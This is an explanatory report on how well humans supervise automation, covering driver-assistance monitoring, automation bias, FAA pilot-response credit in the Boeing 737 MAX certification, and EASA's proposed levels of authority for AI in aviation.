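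A car can request a takeover only if it detects that it is in trouble. Suppose it issues a request in 95 out of 100 dangerous situations, and drivers handle 99% of the requests. In the other five situations the car fails silently, and a driver who is playing a game catches none of the failures. About six of the 100 situations then end in harm, and five of those are silent failures, which better responses to requests could not prevent. Good results on takeover requests are therefore not evidence that silent failures are safe, so the maker also has to show that the car can recognise its own limits.

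### Monitoring the driver

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) reviewed the evidence for the UK Department for Transport in *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*. They concluded that drivers become less attentive when a car assists with both steering and speed, and less attentive still when they may take their hands off the wheel. They had some doubt that current monitoring systems detect inattention reliably and that British drivers would heed the systems' prompts.

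Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings. Some studies report a marked increase in glances away from the road, while some find about the same mental workload as in manual driving. Drivers' reactions to hazards are more directly relevant to safety. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people supervising a hands-off system responded later than when they drove manually, which left them less time before a collision.

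In the Volvo experiments, drivers who got reminders watched the road more. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, they had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% for drivers without reminders. But a camera that tracks a driver's eyes cannot detect whether the driver expects the car to brake.

Steering-wheel sensors are a cruder measure of attention. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. One had several times forgotten to nudge the wheel while on the phone or listening to music, until the car beeped and the system switched itself off. Another found it hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. Because the sensor registers force on the wheel, it may misjudge attentive drivers who apply too little and distracted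 drivers who apply enough out of habit.

Some people keep watching the road even when they are free to stop. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors, who train Dutch driving examiners, in what appeared to be a Level 3 car in real traffic jams. The assessors sat in the back at a dummy wheel, with a screen in place of a windscreen, while a hidden driver drove. They were free to take their eyes off the road, but they generally kept monitoring the traffic and preparing to intervene. However, they were experts on a short trip, and having to describe their thoughts aloud may have kept them attentive.

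### Advice and official decisions

Many supervisors review a recommendation instead of watching a machine act. Their typical error is automation bias, which takes two forms. A caseworker may miss a fraudulent claim because the software did not flag it, or reject an honest claim because the software flagged it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that this bias affects both experts and novices, in teams and individually, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The review also concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency.

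Governments nevertheless rely on such reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argued from the experimental evidence that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argued that the policies cause harm, because a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

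Green relied on existing research and did not measure the miss rates of officials under the 41 policies, some of whom may do better than people in laboratories. Defenders of human oversight, such as Manheim and Homewood, reply that carefully designed oversight can work. The two positions overlap, since Green would also allow oversight that has passed a test.

### Where supervision has worked

The clearest success comes from the same 1993 study that demonstrated complacency. When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel tasks, people who only had to monitor detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Reducing a supervisor's other work can help a great deal, at least for half an hour at a time. But the Volvo drivers had almost nothing else to do, so it may not be enough when failures are much rarer or leave only seconds to react.

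The evidence on training is less discouraging than the review of automation bias suggests, because the effect depends largely on the kind of training. The Volvo employees watched slides and videos about the car's limits but did not practise dealing with them. Onnasch and colleagues mention research in which people handled automation differently after experiencing its failures in training, but none of their 18 experiments included such training. Experiencing one failure may not be enough. For 16 of the Volvo drivers, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag. Bainbridge recommended regular practice, either through a short spell of manual control in every shift or in a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies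 rather than specific responses.

She advised designing automatic systems to fail obviously. Displays can show the value a process should have next to its actual value, though too many flashing red lights will confuse people. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use a method and pace the person can follow, even if that is less efficient, so a buyer may have to accept lower performance to make effective supervision possible.

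More than a quarter of the drivers in the Volvo experiment crashed, although their training had told them that they were responsible for the car's safety. Making supervisors accountable is a common suggestion, and because these drivers faced no penalty, the experiment does not rule out that real consequences could make supervisors more attentive. However, a penalty would not give them more time to react.

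Having enough time may be the hardest condition to meet. Bainbridge thought an operator could shut down a process by hand if it could safely be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was wrong. For somewhat faster failures, she thought operators must rehearse their responses until they can perform them without thinking, on a realistic simulator that covers every category of failure. She wrote that failures that develop within a few seconds require automatic protection, whatever it costs, and that if engineers cannot provide it and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system.

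## How does aircraft certification count on the pilot?

American rules for large aircraft let a manufacturer rely on the pilots even for some of the fast-developing failures that Bainbridge would have left to automatic protection, and official guidance explains when this is allowed. The two most important rules, both in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, are Section 25.1309, which covers aircraft systems and equipment in general, and Section 25.1329, which covers autopilots. A manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a design complies with both.

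### From a failure to a permitted probability

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted four-step process for complying with Section 25.1309, though a manufacturer may propose another.

Engineers begin by listing the ways each function of the aircraft could fail, preferably early in the design. The list includes functions that work incorrectly as well as functions that stop. For example, a motor on an airliner tilts the stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail, to keep the aircraft balanced. One entry would be that the stabiliser tilts without a command and pushes the nose down.

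The engineers then classify each failure by its effect on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else. In the third step, the class determines the highest probability the rule permits for that failure.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly lower safety margins, or significantly more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
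| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Finally, the manufacturer shows that the design stays within the limit. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of components. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The rule also forbids designs in which any single fault could cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is. The FAA makes only narrow exceptions.

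Classifying a failure as less severe therefore saves a great deal of work. For a major failure, a design review and a good service record for similar equipment are often enough. Hazardous and catastrophic failures normally require a detailed safety analysis, and developers of complex systems must work more rigorously when the possible effects are worse.

British regulators arrived at the one-in-a-billion figure while certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave a target of one in 10 million. Checking the combined risk of every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the target, or one in a billion. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft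 designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. It warns that meeting the figure proves little if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### Where the pilot enters

At the second step, when engineers classify a failure, they may consider the crew's ability to notice it and limit its effects. The FAA calls this "credit".

Certification rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. If a failure would destroy the aircraft without crew action, but the manufacturer can argue that the crew will correct it with a significantly higher workload, the failure is classed as major instead. It is then allowed 10,000 times as often, and a single fault is allowed to cause it. The aircraft is as safe as the catastrophic limit requires only if crews correct at least 9,999 of every 10,000 such failures. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 30,000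 staged failures, with the crew correcting every one.

The FAA does not ask for any such proof, and its guidance describes numerical estimates of crew error as "not currently considered feasible". The manufacturer instead verifies that the aircraft will indicate the failure, that the crew will recognise the indication, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. Engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists make these judgements, using simulator or flight tests if the situation is complex. If they find that the crew can recognise the failure and that the response does not overload them, the analysis may treat the response as successful, which in effect assumes a miss rate of zero.

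Some of the guidance limits the credit a manufacturer can take for the crew's response. The response must not require exceptional skill or strength, or substitute for sound design. The manufacturer should also work out what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. If the crew cannot do what the analysis requires, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. But classifying a failure also depends on a judgement about the crew, since one criterion for a hazardous failure is that it leaves them too overloaded to perform reliably. A manufacturer that overestimates pilots may therefore put a failure in too mild a class and never do the analysis that would have exposed the mistake.

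### Recognition and reaction times for autopilots

The autopilot rule, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, forbids an autopilot from causing hazardous loads or deviations from the flight path, even when it malfunctions. The rule assumes that the pilot begins to correct the malfunction "within a reasonable period of time".

The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) describes a test that allows for the time a pilot needs to notice and react to an autopilot fault. Testers introduce the fault under the worst relevant combination of weight, speed, altitude and other conditions. They identify the moment at which a pilot would recognise it, then wait a set reaction time before recovering. For a "hardover", in which the autopilot suddenly drives a control to its limit, the recognition time should normally be at least one second. A slow drift can take much longer to notice, and in cruise a gradual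 sideways drift may go unnoticed for a significant time unless the aircraft has an alert for excessive bank.

The reaction time depends on how closely the pilot is likely to be watching:

- Three seconds in climb, cruise, descent and holding
- One second during manoeuvres and on approach
- No delay in the last part of a landing, for example below 80 feet

If an autopilot fault during a test approach makes the aircraft sink too far before the pilot recovers, the manufacturer must set a greater minimum height for using the autopilot, which pilots are given in the flight manual. Aircraft certification thus allows for some human delay, unlike a rule that only tells a driver to pay attention.

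However, the tests measure what the aircraft does during a fixed delay, not how long airline pilots actually take to react. The three-second and one-second delays already appeared in an FAA circular (1965), which based them on procedures that required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and autopilot at all times. The experiments on supervision give reason to doubt that people can monitor a reliable machine that steadily.

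### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. MCAS was part of the flight controls, not an autopilot, and it operated only when a pilot was flying by hand.

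*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how Boeing assessed this function. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by tilting the stabiliser. Once the wing flaps were retracted, a high reading from either of two angle sensors was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser again five seconds later.

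Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated wrongly and moved the stabiliser as far as it could, and classified this failure as major in normal flight. It assumed that pilots would readily notice the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls, and would act immediately to relieve the force. It also assumed that if the stabiliser kept moving, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow a memorised procedure, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

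Boeing also had pilots evaluate the failure in a simulator, where it moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots faced none of the distractions that the sensor's false reading could cause on a real MAX. That reading could also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots evaluate the failure in a simulator again, and kept the same class.

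According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, congressional investigators found that one Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The times in the FAA's autopilot tests can also add up to four seconds, with one for recognition and three for reaction. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* adds that Boeing learned during development that pilots might be slow to diagnose the malfunction, but changed neither the design nor the training.

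The test pilot's slow response contradicted the assumption behind the failure's hazard classification. One response cannot establish how often airline crews would be late, but a test pilot is probably better prepared than most airline pilots. If Boeing had reclassified the failure as catastrophic, the ban on single faults would have ruled out a design in which one bad sensor could trigger it. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated MCAS commands as the second.

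### Three crews with the same failure

Three crews are known to have faced this failure in passenger service before regulators grounded the aircraft. The NTSB compared the three flights using flight recorder data.

The first crew was flying a Lion Air aircraft in Indonesia. The left angle sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and the captain's stick shaker ran throughout the flight. After MCAS pushed the nose down several times, the crew noticed the pattern and switched off the electric trim. The captain switched it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and switched it off for good. The crew flew on to their destination, trimming by hand.

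A different crew flew the same aircraft on its next flight, on October 29, 2018, with the same sensor fault. They countered the first two MCAS commands and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

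Nine days later, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the effects of a false angle reading and instructing pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. The third crew, flying for Ethiopian Airlines on March 10, 2019, discussed the switches, and the recorded data suggest that they used them. But by then the stabiliser was tilted so far that the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The data indicate that the electric trim was on again about 32 seconds before impact. The pilots made two brief corrections, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

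The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that recovered did so only after several activations. Three flights are too few to estimate a miss rate, but they undermine the assumption that pilots will respond immediately.

### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It also faulted the FAA's guidance, which let manufacturers assume pilots would respond correctly but didn't clearly explain how to account for multiple alerts. The same assumptions could therefore affect other aircraft, and the NTSB asked the FAA to have manufacturers check them. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said Boeing and the FAA had both been wrong about how pilots would respond, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019).

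Aviation authorities from nine other jurisdictions joined the FAA and NASA in a second review. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA's guidance on pilots' recognition and reaction times needed updating. The review's chairman questioned whether certification sufficiently considered multiple alarms and startled pilots, and whether training could prepare crews for failures they had never experienced. He argued that designers should remove hazards where possible and avoid making the pilot the main protection.

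The joint review team also explained how so serious a weakness passed certification. Boeing had certified the MAX as a modification of a design that the FAA first approved in 1967, so the assessment concentrated on the parts that had changed. This approach worked for separate changes but handled their combined effects and human factors poorly. Reuters quoted the team's finding that the certification documents did not treat MCAS as "a complete and integrated function". The FAA also knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Boeing employees did some of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and the team found that they had faced "undue pressures".

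*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, was harsher. It blamed faulty assumptions about pilots, production pressure, Boeing's lack of openness and weak oversight by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee responded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the regulations needed to be fixed.

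The NTSB and the joint review found weaknesses in the official method, and an honest manufacturer could have followed it and made the same assumption as Boeing. The problem may therefore extend beyond the concealment that the committee alleged in the case of the MAX, though a more open company would presumably have told the FAA about the slow test pilot.

### What has changed since the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. Section 115 led the FAA to emphasise in its guidance that manufacturers should clearly document certain technical details, failure modes and pilots' response times. This makes it easier for an official to find and question an assumption like Boeing's, but does not by itself require evidence that the assumption is true.

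The FAA then amended Section 25.1309 in a rule published in August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) and replaced its 1988 general safety guidance. The amended rule formally includes the hazardous class and sets requirements for faults that can stay hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous. The new guidance contains the checks on crew responses and the instruction to consider a late or missing response.

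In 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules and guidance. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought later research had probably produced better methods. Five years after the recommendation, the FAA still called such estimates infeasible in its new guidance.

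Industry has also proposed methods. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) reviewed the MAX investigations and made 15 recommendations, on subjects including pilot response times and the choice of representative pilots for tests. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) went to the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities. Regulators are not obliged to adopt either the recommendations or the analysis. The FAA lists its autopilot guidance, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), as active.

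By 2026, the reforms had had little time to affect complete new airliners. The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains that a manufacturer generally has to meet the rules in force when it applies for certification, but can sometimes use older ones for a modified aircraft. Boeing applied to certify the first MAX in June 2012 and received approval in March 2017. A project of the same length that began when the amended rule appeared would finish in 2029. Aircraft already in service do not have to go through the new assessment just because the rule has changed.

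### The case for relying on pilots

Airline pilots are much better prepared to supervise a machine than the drivers in the Volvo experiments were. They hold licences, practise emergencies in simulators and take regular tests. They normally work in pairs, so one can fly while the other goes through a checklist. Crews have written procedures for known failures and rehearse the most urgent ones until they know them by heart.

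The safety record also supports giving pilots some credit in certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Certification had relied on pilots for decades by then. If crews often mishandled common failures, crashes would presumably be more frequent.

This record does not show how often crews fail to correct a failure, though, because investigators study crashes far more thoroughly than successful recoveries. Suppose crews have to correct one otherwise fatal failure in every 10,000 flights. At one crash per 2.5 million flights, they would miss at most one in 250. If such failures occur only once in 100,000 flights, crews could miss as many as one in 25. Both figures are far above the one in 10,000 that a change from catastrophic to major implies. A good average across many familiar failures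 could also hide a very poor response to an unfamiliar one.

The first Lion Air crew is perhaps the best example in the pilots' favour. They dealt with a malfunction that nobody had trained them for, at a time when most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. A person can try a switch, see what happens and try again, which is useful when designers have failed to foresee a problem. But this recovery did not protect the next crew, because although the captain reported several alerts to an engineer after landing, the aircraft took off again with the fault still present.

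Without any pilot credit, manufacturers would need automatic protection against many more failures, and each new protective system could itself malfunction. MCAS, for example, was an automatic correction for a handling problem. Pilot credit is therefore easier to justify when it is limited to failures that crews recognise easily and have time to correct, in aircraft that can tolerate a late response.

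### How aviation does on the five conditions

Pilots who supervise automation usually have working controls and the authority to use them. MAX pilots had switches that disconnected the electric trim, but these also disabled the thumb switches they used to correct the stabiliser quickly. The Ethiopian crew could therefore stop MCAS only by giving up the easiest way to reverse the stabiliser movement it had already caused. This made their means of intervening less effective than Boeing's analysis implied.

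Pilots also meet the skill condition for failures they practise. But MCAS did not behave like the runaway stabiliser in the procedure. Boeing expected pilots to recognise that failure from continuous movement, whereas MCAS ran for about ten seconds, stopped when the pilots corrected it, and started again five seconds later. Each correction seemed to work, which could make it harder for pilots to see that they needed to disconnect the stabiliser.

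Certification allows fairly well for the time pilots need to respond when the manufacturer tests the aircraft with a realistic delay and limits its use accordingly. The autopilot rules do this if the official delays are long enough. In the MAX, the second Lion Air crew kept the aircraft flying for several minutes after MCAS first activated, so they needed more than a quick reaction. They also needed time to diagnose the fault, and MCAS kept interrupting them.

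The MAX's clearest failure was in the information it gave pilots. FAA rules require alerts that pilots can understand even when several appear at once. The accident crews had a shaking control column and conflicting displays of speed and altitude, but no alert that identified MCAS as the cause of the nose-down movement. The NTSB recommended diagnostic tools that would direct pilots to the most urgent action.

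Aviation as a whole falls short in measuring how well pilots perform. Examiners test individual pilots on known emergencies, and manufacturers try out some failures in simulators, but the FAA does not require anyone to measure how often crews miss the failures that a manufacturer expects them to catch. Such a test would be worthwhile even if it were too small to confirm a miss rate as low as one in 10,000. Putting a few dozen ordinary airline crews through the complete sensor failure, with every alert active and without telling them what was coming, could have shown Boeing that an immediate response was far from certain.

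## How far will aviation regulators let AI act without a pilot?

Aircraft certification already relies on pilots to catch the failures of ordinary software. Software that learns from data is harder to verify, which gives regulators a reason to rely on pilots even more. EASA's draft rules do so in part, covering AI that assists people or shares tasks with them but not AI that acts with little or no supervision. They also exclude AI whose failure could be catastrophic, even if a pilot is supervising it.

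### EASA's levels of authority

EASA classifies AI by how much authority a person hands over to it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog post on the agency's latest guidance, describes the subdivisions.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1A | Improves what the user perceives | Makes every decision |
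| 1B | Helps the user choose | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Chooses and carries out actions that serve the user's goal | Keeps control and can override it |
| 2B | Works towards a shared goal as a teammate | Stays mainly responsible and can override it |
| 3A | Has full authority to decide and act | Steps in from a distance when alerted |
| 3B | Has full authority to decide and act | Nothing |

An AI-enhanced weather radar would be Level 1A, and a system that suggests better routes would be Level 1B. A system that adjusts the autopilot under supervision would be Level 2A.

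At every level, the applicant must describe the system and assess its safety, security and ethical risks. How much further evidence the applicant must provide depends on the level and on how much harm a failure could do. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that the AI works safely within a declared set of operating conditions, that its training data represent those conditions, and that testers have tried abnormal and borderline cases. The declared conditions replace the traceable requirements that learned systems lack. According to mefby, the agency accepts that nobody can check every behaviour and aims to keep the uncertainty within known bounds.

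The evidence about people changes more from level to level. At Level 1, the user needs explanations that are useful when making a decision. At Level 2, the applicant must also show that the person and the AI share an understanding of the situation, can pass tasks to each other and can recover from each other's errors. At Level 3A, the remote person needs an alert in time to act, but this safeguard doesn't work if the AI does not detect its own failure. For operations that no person monitors, the draft guidance suggests an independent "operational oversight system" that imitates a human monitor, though that system would also miss some problems.

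EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the person could realistically do what is expected of them when something goes wrong, and how the applicant has dealt with alerts, training and the ability to override. Asking these questions is better than merely requiring a supervisor, but an applicant could answer them all without measuring how often people miss the system's errors.

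### Why the proposed rules stop at Level 2

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary written for drone operators, lists what they exclude besides Level 3:

- systems that could fail catastrophically
- systems that keep learning while in use
- hybrids of machine learning and symbolic reasoning with a high safety impact
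- AI tools that verify other systems without an independent human check

EASA's proposed rules leave out Level 3 partly because the agency wrote guidance for Levels 1 and 2 first. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rules, bases them on guidance from March 2024 that covered only those two levels. The agency intended that guidance as a baseline for Level 3, but did not release draft guidance exploring Level 3 until June 2026, seven months after proposing the rules. It took comments on the draft until August (EASA, 2026). The draft, which is not binding, considers operations in which the user is remote or absent.

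The exclusion of AI systems whose failure could be catastrophic is better evidence of a certification gap, because it applies to assistants and teammates too. A maker therefore cannot get such a system approved just by calling it Level 2. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it was deliberately limiting how critical AI systems could be at first, to keep innovation within "manageable safety boundaries".

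However, the limit may be less firm than it looks. Makers of other aircraft systems can count on the crew's response when they classify failures. If EASA allows the same for AI, a maker could bring a system within the rules by relying on the pilot to handle its failures. A second proposal, which will adapt the general framework to airworthiness, flight operations and other fields, should make it clearer whether EASA will allow this.

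EASA planned that proposal for 2026 but had not published it by September. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter limit. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and cautioned against giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. Such a limit would rule out much of Level 2. Pilots have an interest in keeping their jobs, but they also complain that crews cannot scrutinise opaque systems, and inspectors face the same difficulty. Approvals may be slow in any case. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, told Halldale that EASA expects none at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050.

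### The American position and the missing standard

The FAA has no equivalent set of levels. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls for working within existing safety processes and introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is lower. It distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service, because the latter could change after approval. The roadmap also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, which fits poorly with EASA's term "human-AI teaming". The two agencies are nevertheless working together. Their leaders will regularly review progress on certification and flight-deck automation, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026).

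Both regulators would benefit from an agreed engineering standard for machine learning. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Slides from August 2025 on SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* later gave December 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification* reports that the committee has put a seventh draft out for comment.

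EUROCAE plans a further document for June 2027 on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The main standard would give makers a common process for developing and checking learned components, but like DO-178C, it would not establish a failure rate.

### Could one airline pilot rest while the other flies?

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed removing a human supervisor without adding any learned software. Under "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other slept. A later step would be single-pilot operations, with only one pilot aboard. EASA commissioned a study of whether either could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls.

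*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes research on letting one pilot rest during cruise. The researchers, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, reviewed earlier studies, interviewed manufacturers and conducted a large survey. They then mapped what two pilots do in each phase of flight and considered what would happen with only one. Two simulator experiments provided further evidence, one on sleepiness, fatigue and boredom in an Airbus A320 simulator and the other on normal flights and failures in an A350 simulator. The experiments assumed that the resting pilot would be away for 150 minutes, including 15 minutes to recover after waking, during which that pilot could not act or join in decisions.

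Most participants in the failure experiment found this recovery period hard to follow. Several called it artificial, since a captain who wakes to an emergency is unlikely to sit and wait. But earlier research suggests that grogginess after sleep can impair people for up to 35 minutes, and people judge their own recovery poorly. The sleep experiment found no effect on crews' performance, although few pilots took part. In its engine-fire test, the resting pilot had been awake for less than three minutes but was already back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the test did not show how one pilot would manage alone.

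Two pilots also check each other. In one test, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found nothing that could replace a colleague across the full range of decisions.

A colleague will also notice if a pilot falls ill. An earlier simulation suggested that noticing takes 90 seconds on average, and Rutten and colleagues concluded that a replacement system would have to do about as well. Cameras and heart-rate sensors were not accurate enough, particularly for subtle or partial incapacity. A system that checks for strange commands would be slow in cruise, when a healthy pilot may give no commands for a long time. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because healthy pilots take one slightly more than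 every two hours on average, and a pilot who had to leave the controls would count as incapacitated while the only replacement was still half asleep.

EASA's study could not sufficiently demonstrate that, with current cockpits, one pilot in cruise was as safe as two. It did not prove that one pilot was more dangerous, either. The technology was part of the problem, but so was missing evidence. Manufacturers had not supplied details of some planned systems, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work.

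After the study, EASA redirected its rulemaking towards advanced cockpit technology for two-pilot crews. It may reconsider smaller crews if experience with two pilots shows that monitoring and workload aids improve safety. This lets manufacturers collect evidence while a second pilot is still there to help. The study also set an unusually demanding comparison, because any replacement must match what the second pilot does, and regulators have never required proof, to the same standard, of how reliably that pilot does it.

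### Landing when nobody can take over

Aviation authorities have nevertheless approved some automated systems to act when no person could intervene in time. The oldest example is automatic landing. A British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight in 1965, and airliners now land themselves in fog so thick that the pilots may see almost nothing before the wheels touch. If the autopilot failed a few feet above the runway, the pilots would have no time to take over. For the thickest fog, authorities therefore require a "fail-operational" system, which can complete the landing with its remaining equipment after a failure.

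This can be verified because the task is short and tightly defined. The aircraft follows radio beams to a surveyed runway, using conventional control software. Suppose two independent channels each fail once in 10,000 hours, and both are working 30 seconds before touchdown. The chance that both fail before landing is less than one in a trillion. Real channels can share faults, so engineers cannot rely on this figure alone, but 30 seconds leaves little time for a second failure. Manufacturers can also simulate many landings with different winds and beam errors, and check the simulations against real landings. The pilots still matter earlier in the approach, when they can climb away if equipment fails.

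Garmin, an American avionics company, took automatic landing further with Autoland, a system mainly for light aircraft flown by one person. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button, or the system can activate itself. It chooses an airport, broadcasts its plan by radio, lands and stops the aircraft. The FAA first approved it in 2020, on the Piper M600. Choosing an airport is more complicated than following a radio beam, but it still depends on known factors such as runway length, weather, terrain and fuel.

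Autoland is also much easier to justify because the alternative is an incapacitated pilot. A system that landed safely nine times out of ten would be unacceptable on an airliner, but it would save most people whose only pilot was unconscious. Garmin's system may be far more reliable than that. The company must still ensure that the system does not endanger a healthy pilot by activating unnecessarily, but its safety case can rely partly on the pilot's ability to switch it off.

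Autoland was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the two pilots put on oxygen masks and the system activated automatically. The pilots let it land the aircraft near Denver. The landing was valuable evidence that the whole sequence works outside a test, but it was a single success, and the pilots were conscious and could have intervened.

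EASA's draft guidance would extend similar reasoning to AI. Certification has traditionally considered the harm a system could do by failing, but not the accidents it might prevent. Under a proposed "net safety benefit", an AI system that made flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance requirement one level lower. According to mefby, this reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and a special EASA board would decide each case.

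### Pilotless passengers and remote supervisors

China has gone further by approving a passenger aircraft with no pilot aboard. Its aviation authority certified the design of EHang's EH216-S, an electric two-seater with 16 propellers, in October 2023. In March 2025, it authorised two companies to carry passengers commercially. The passengers have no flight controls, and staff monitor the aircraft from the ground.

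The authority wrote special conditions for the EH216-S instead of trying to settle whether pilotless flight is safe in general. The aircraft makes short, low flights along preset routes, so it does not need a learned system to decide where to go. Its many propellers provide some redundancy if a motor fails. Eding Yi asks in the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) what would authorise an air taxi to choose a new route when circumstances change in mid-air. Preset routes largely avoid that problem, so the Chinese approval is weak evidence about aircraft that must choose new routes in flight.

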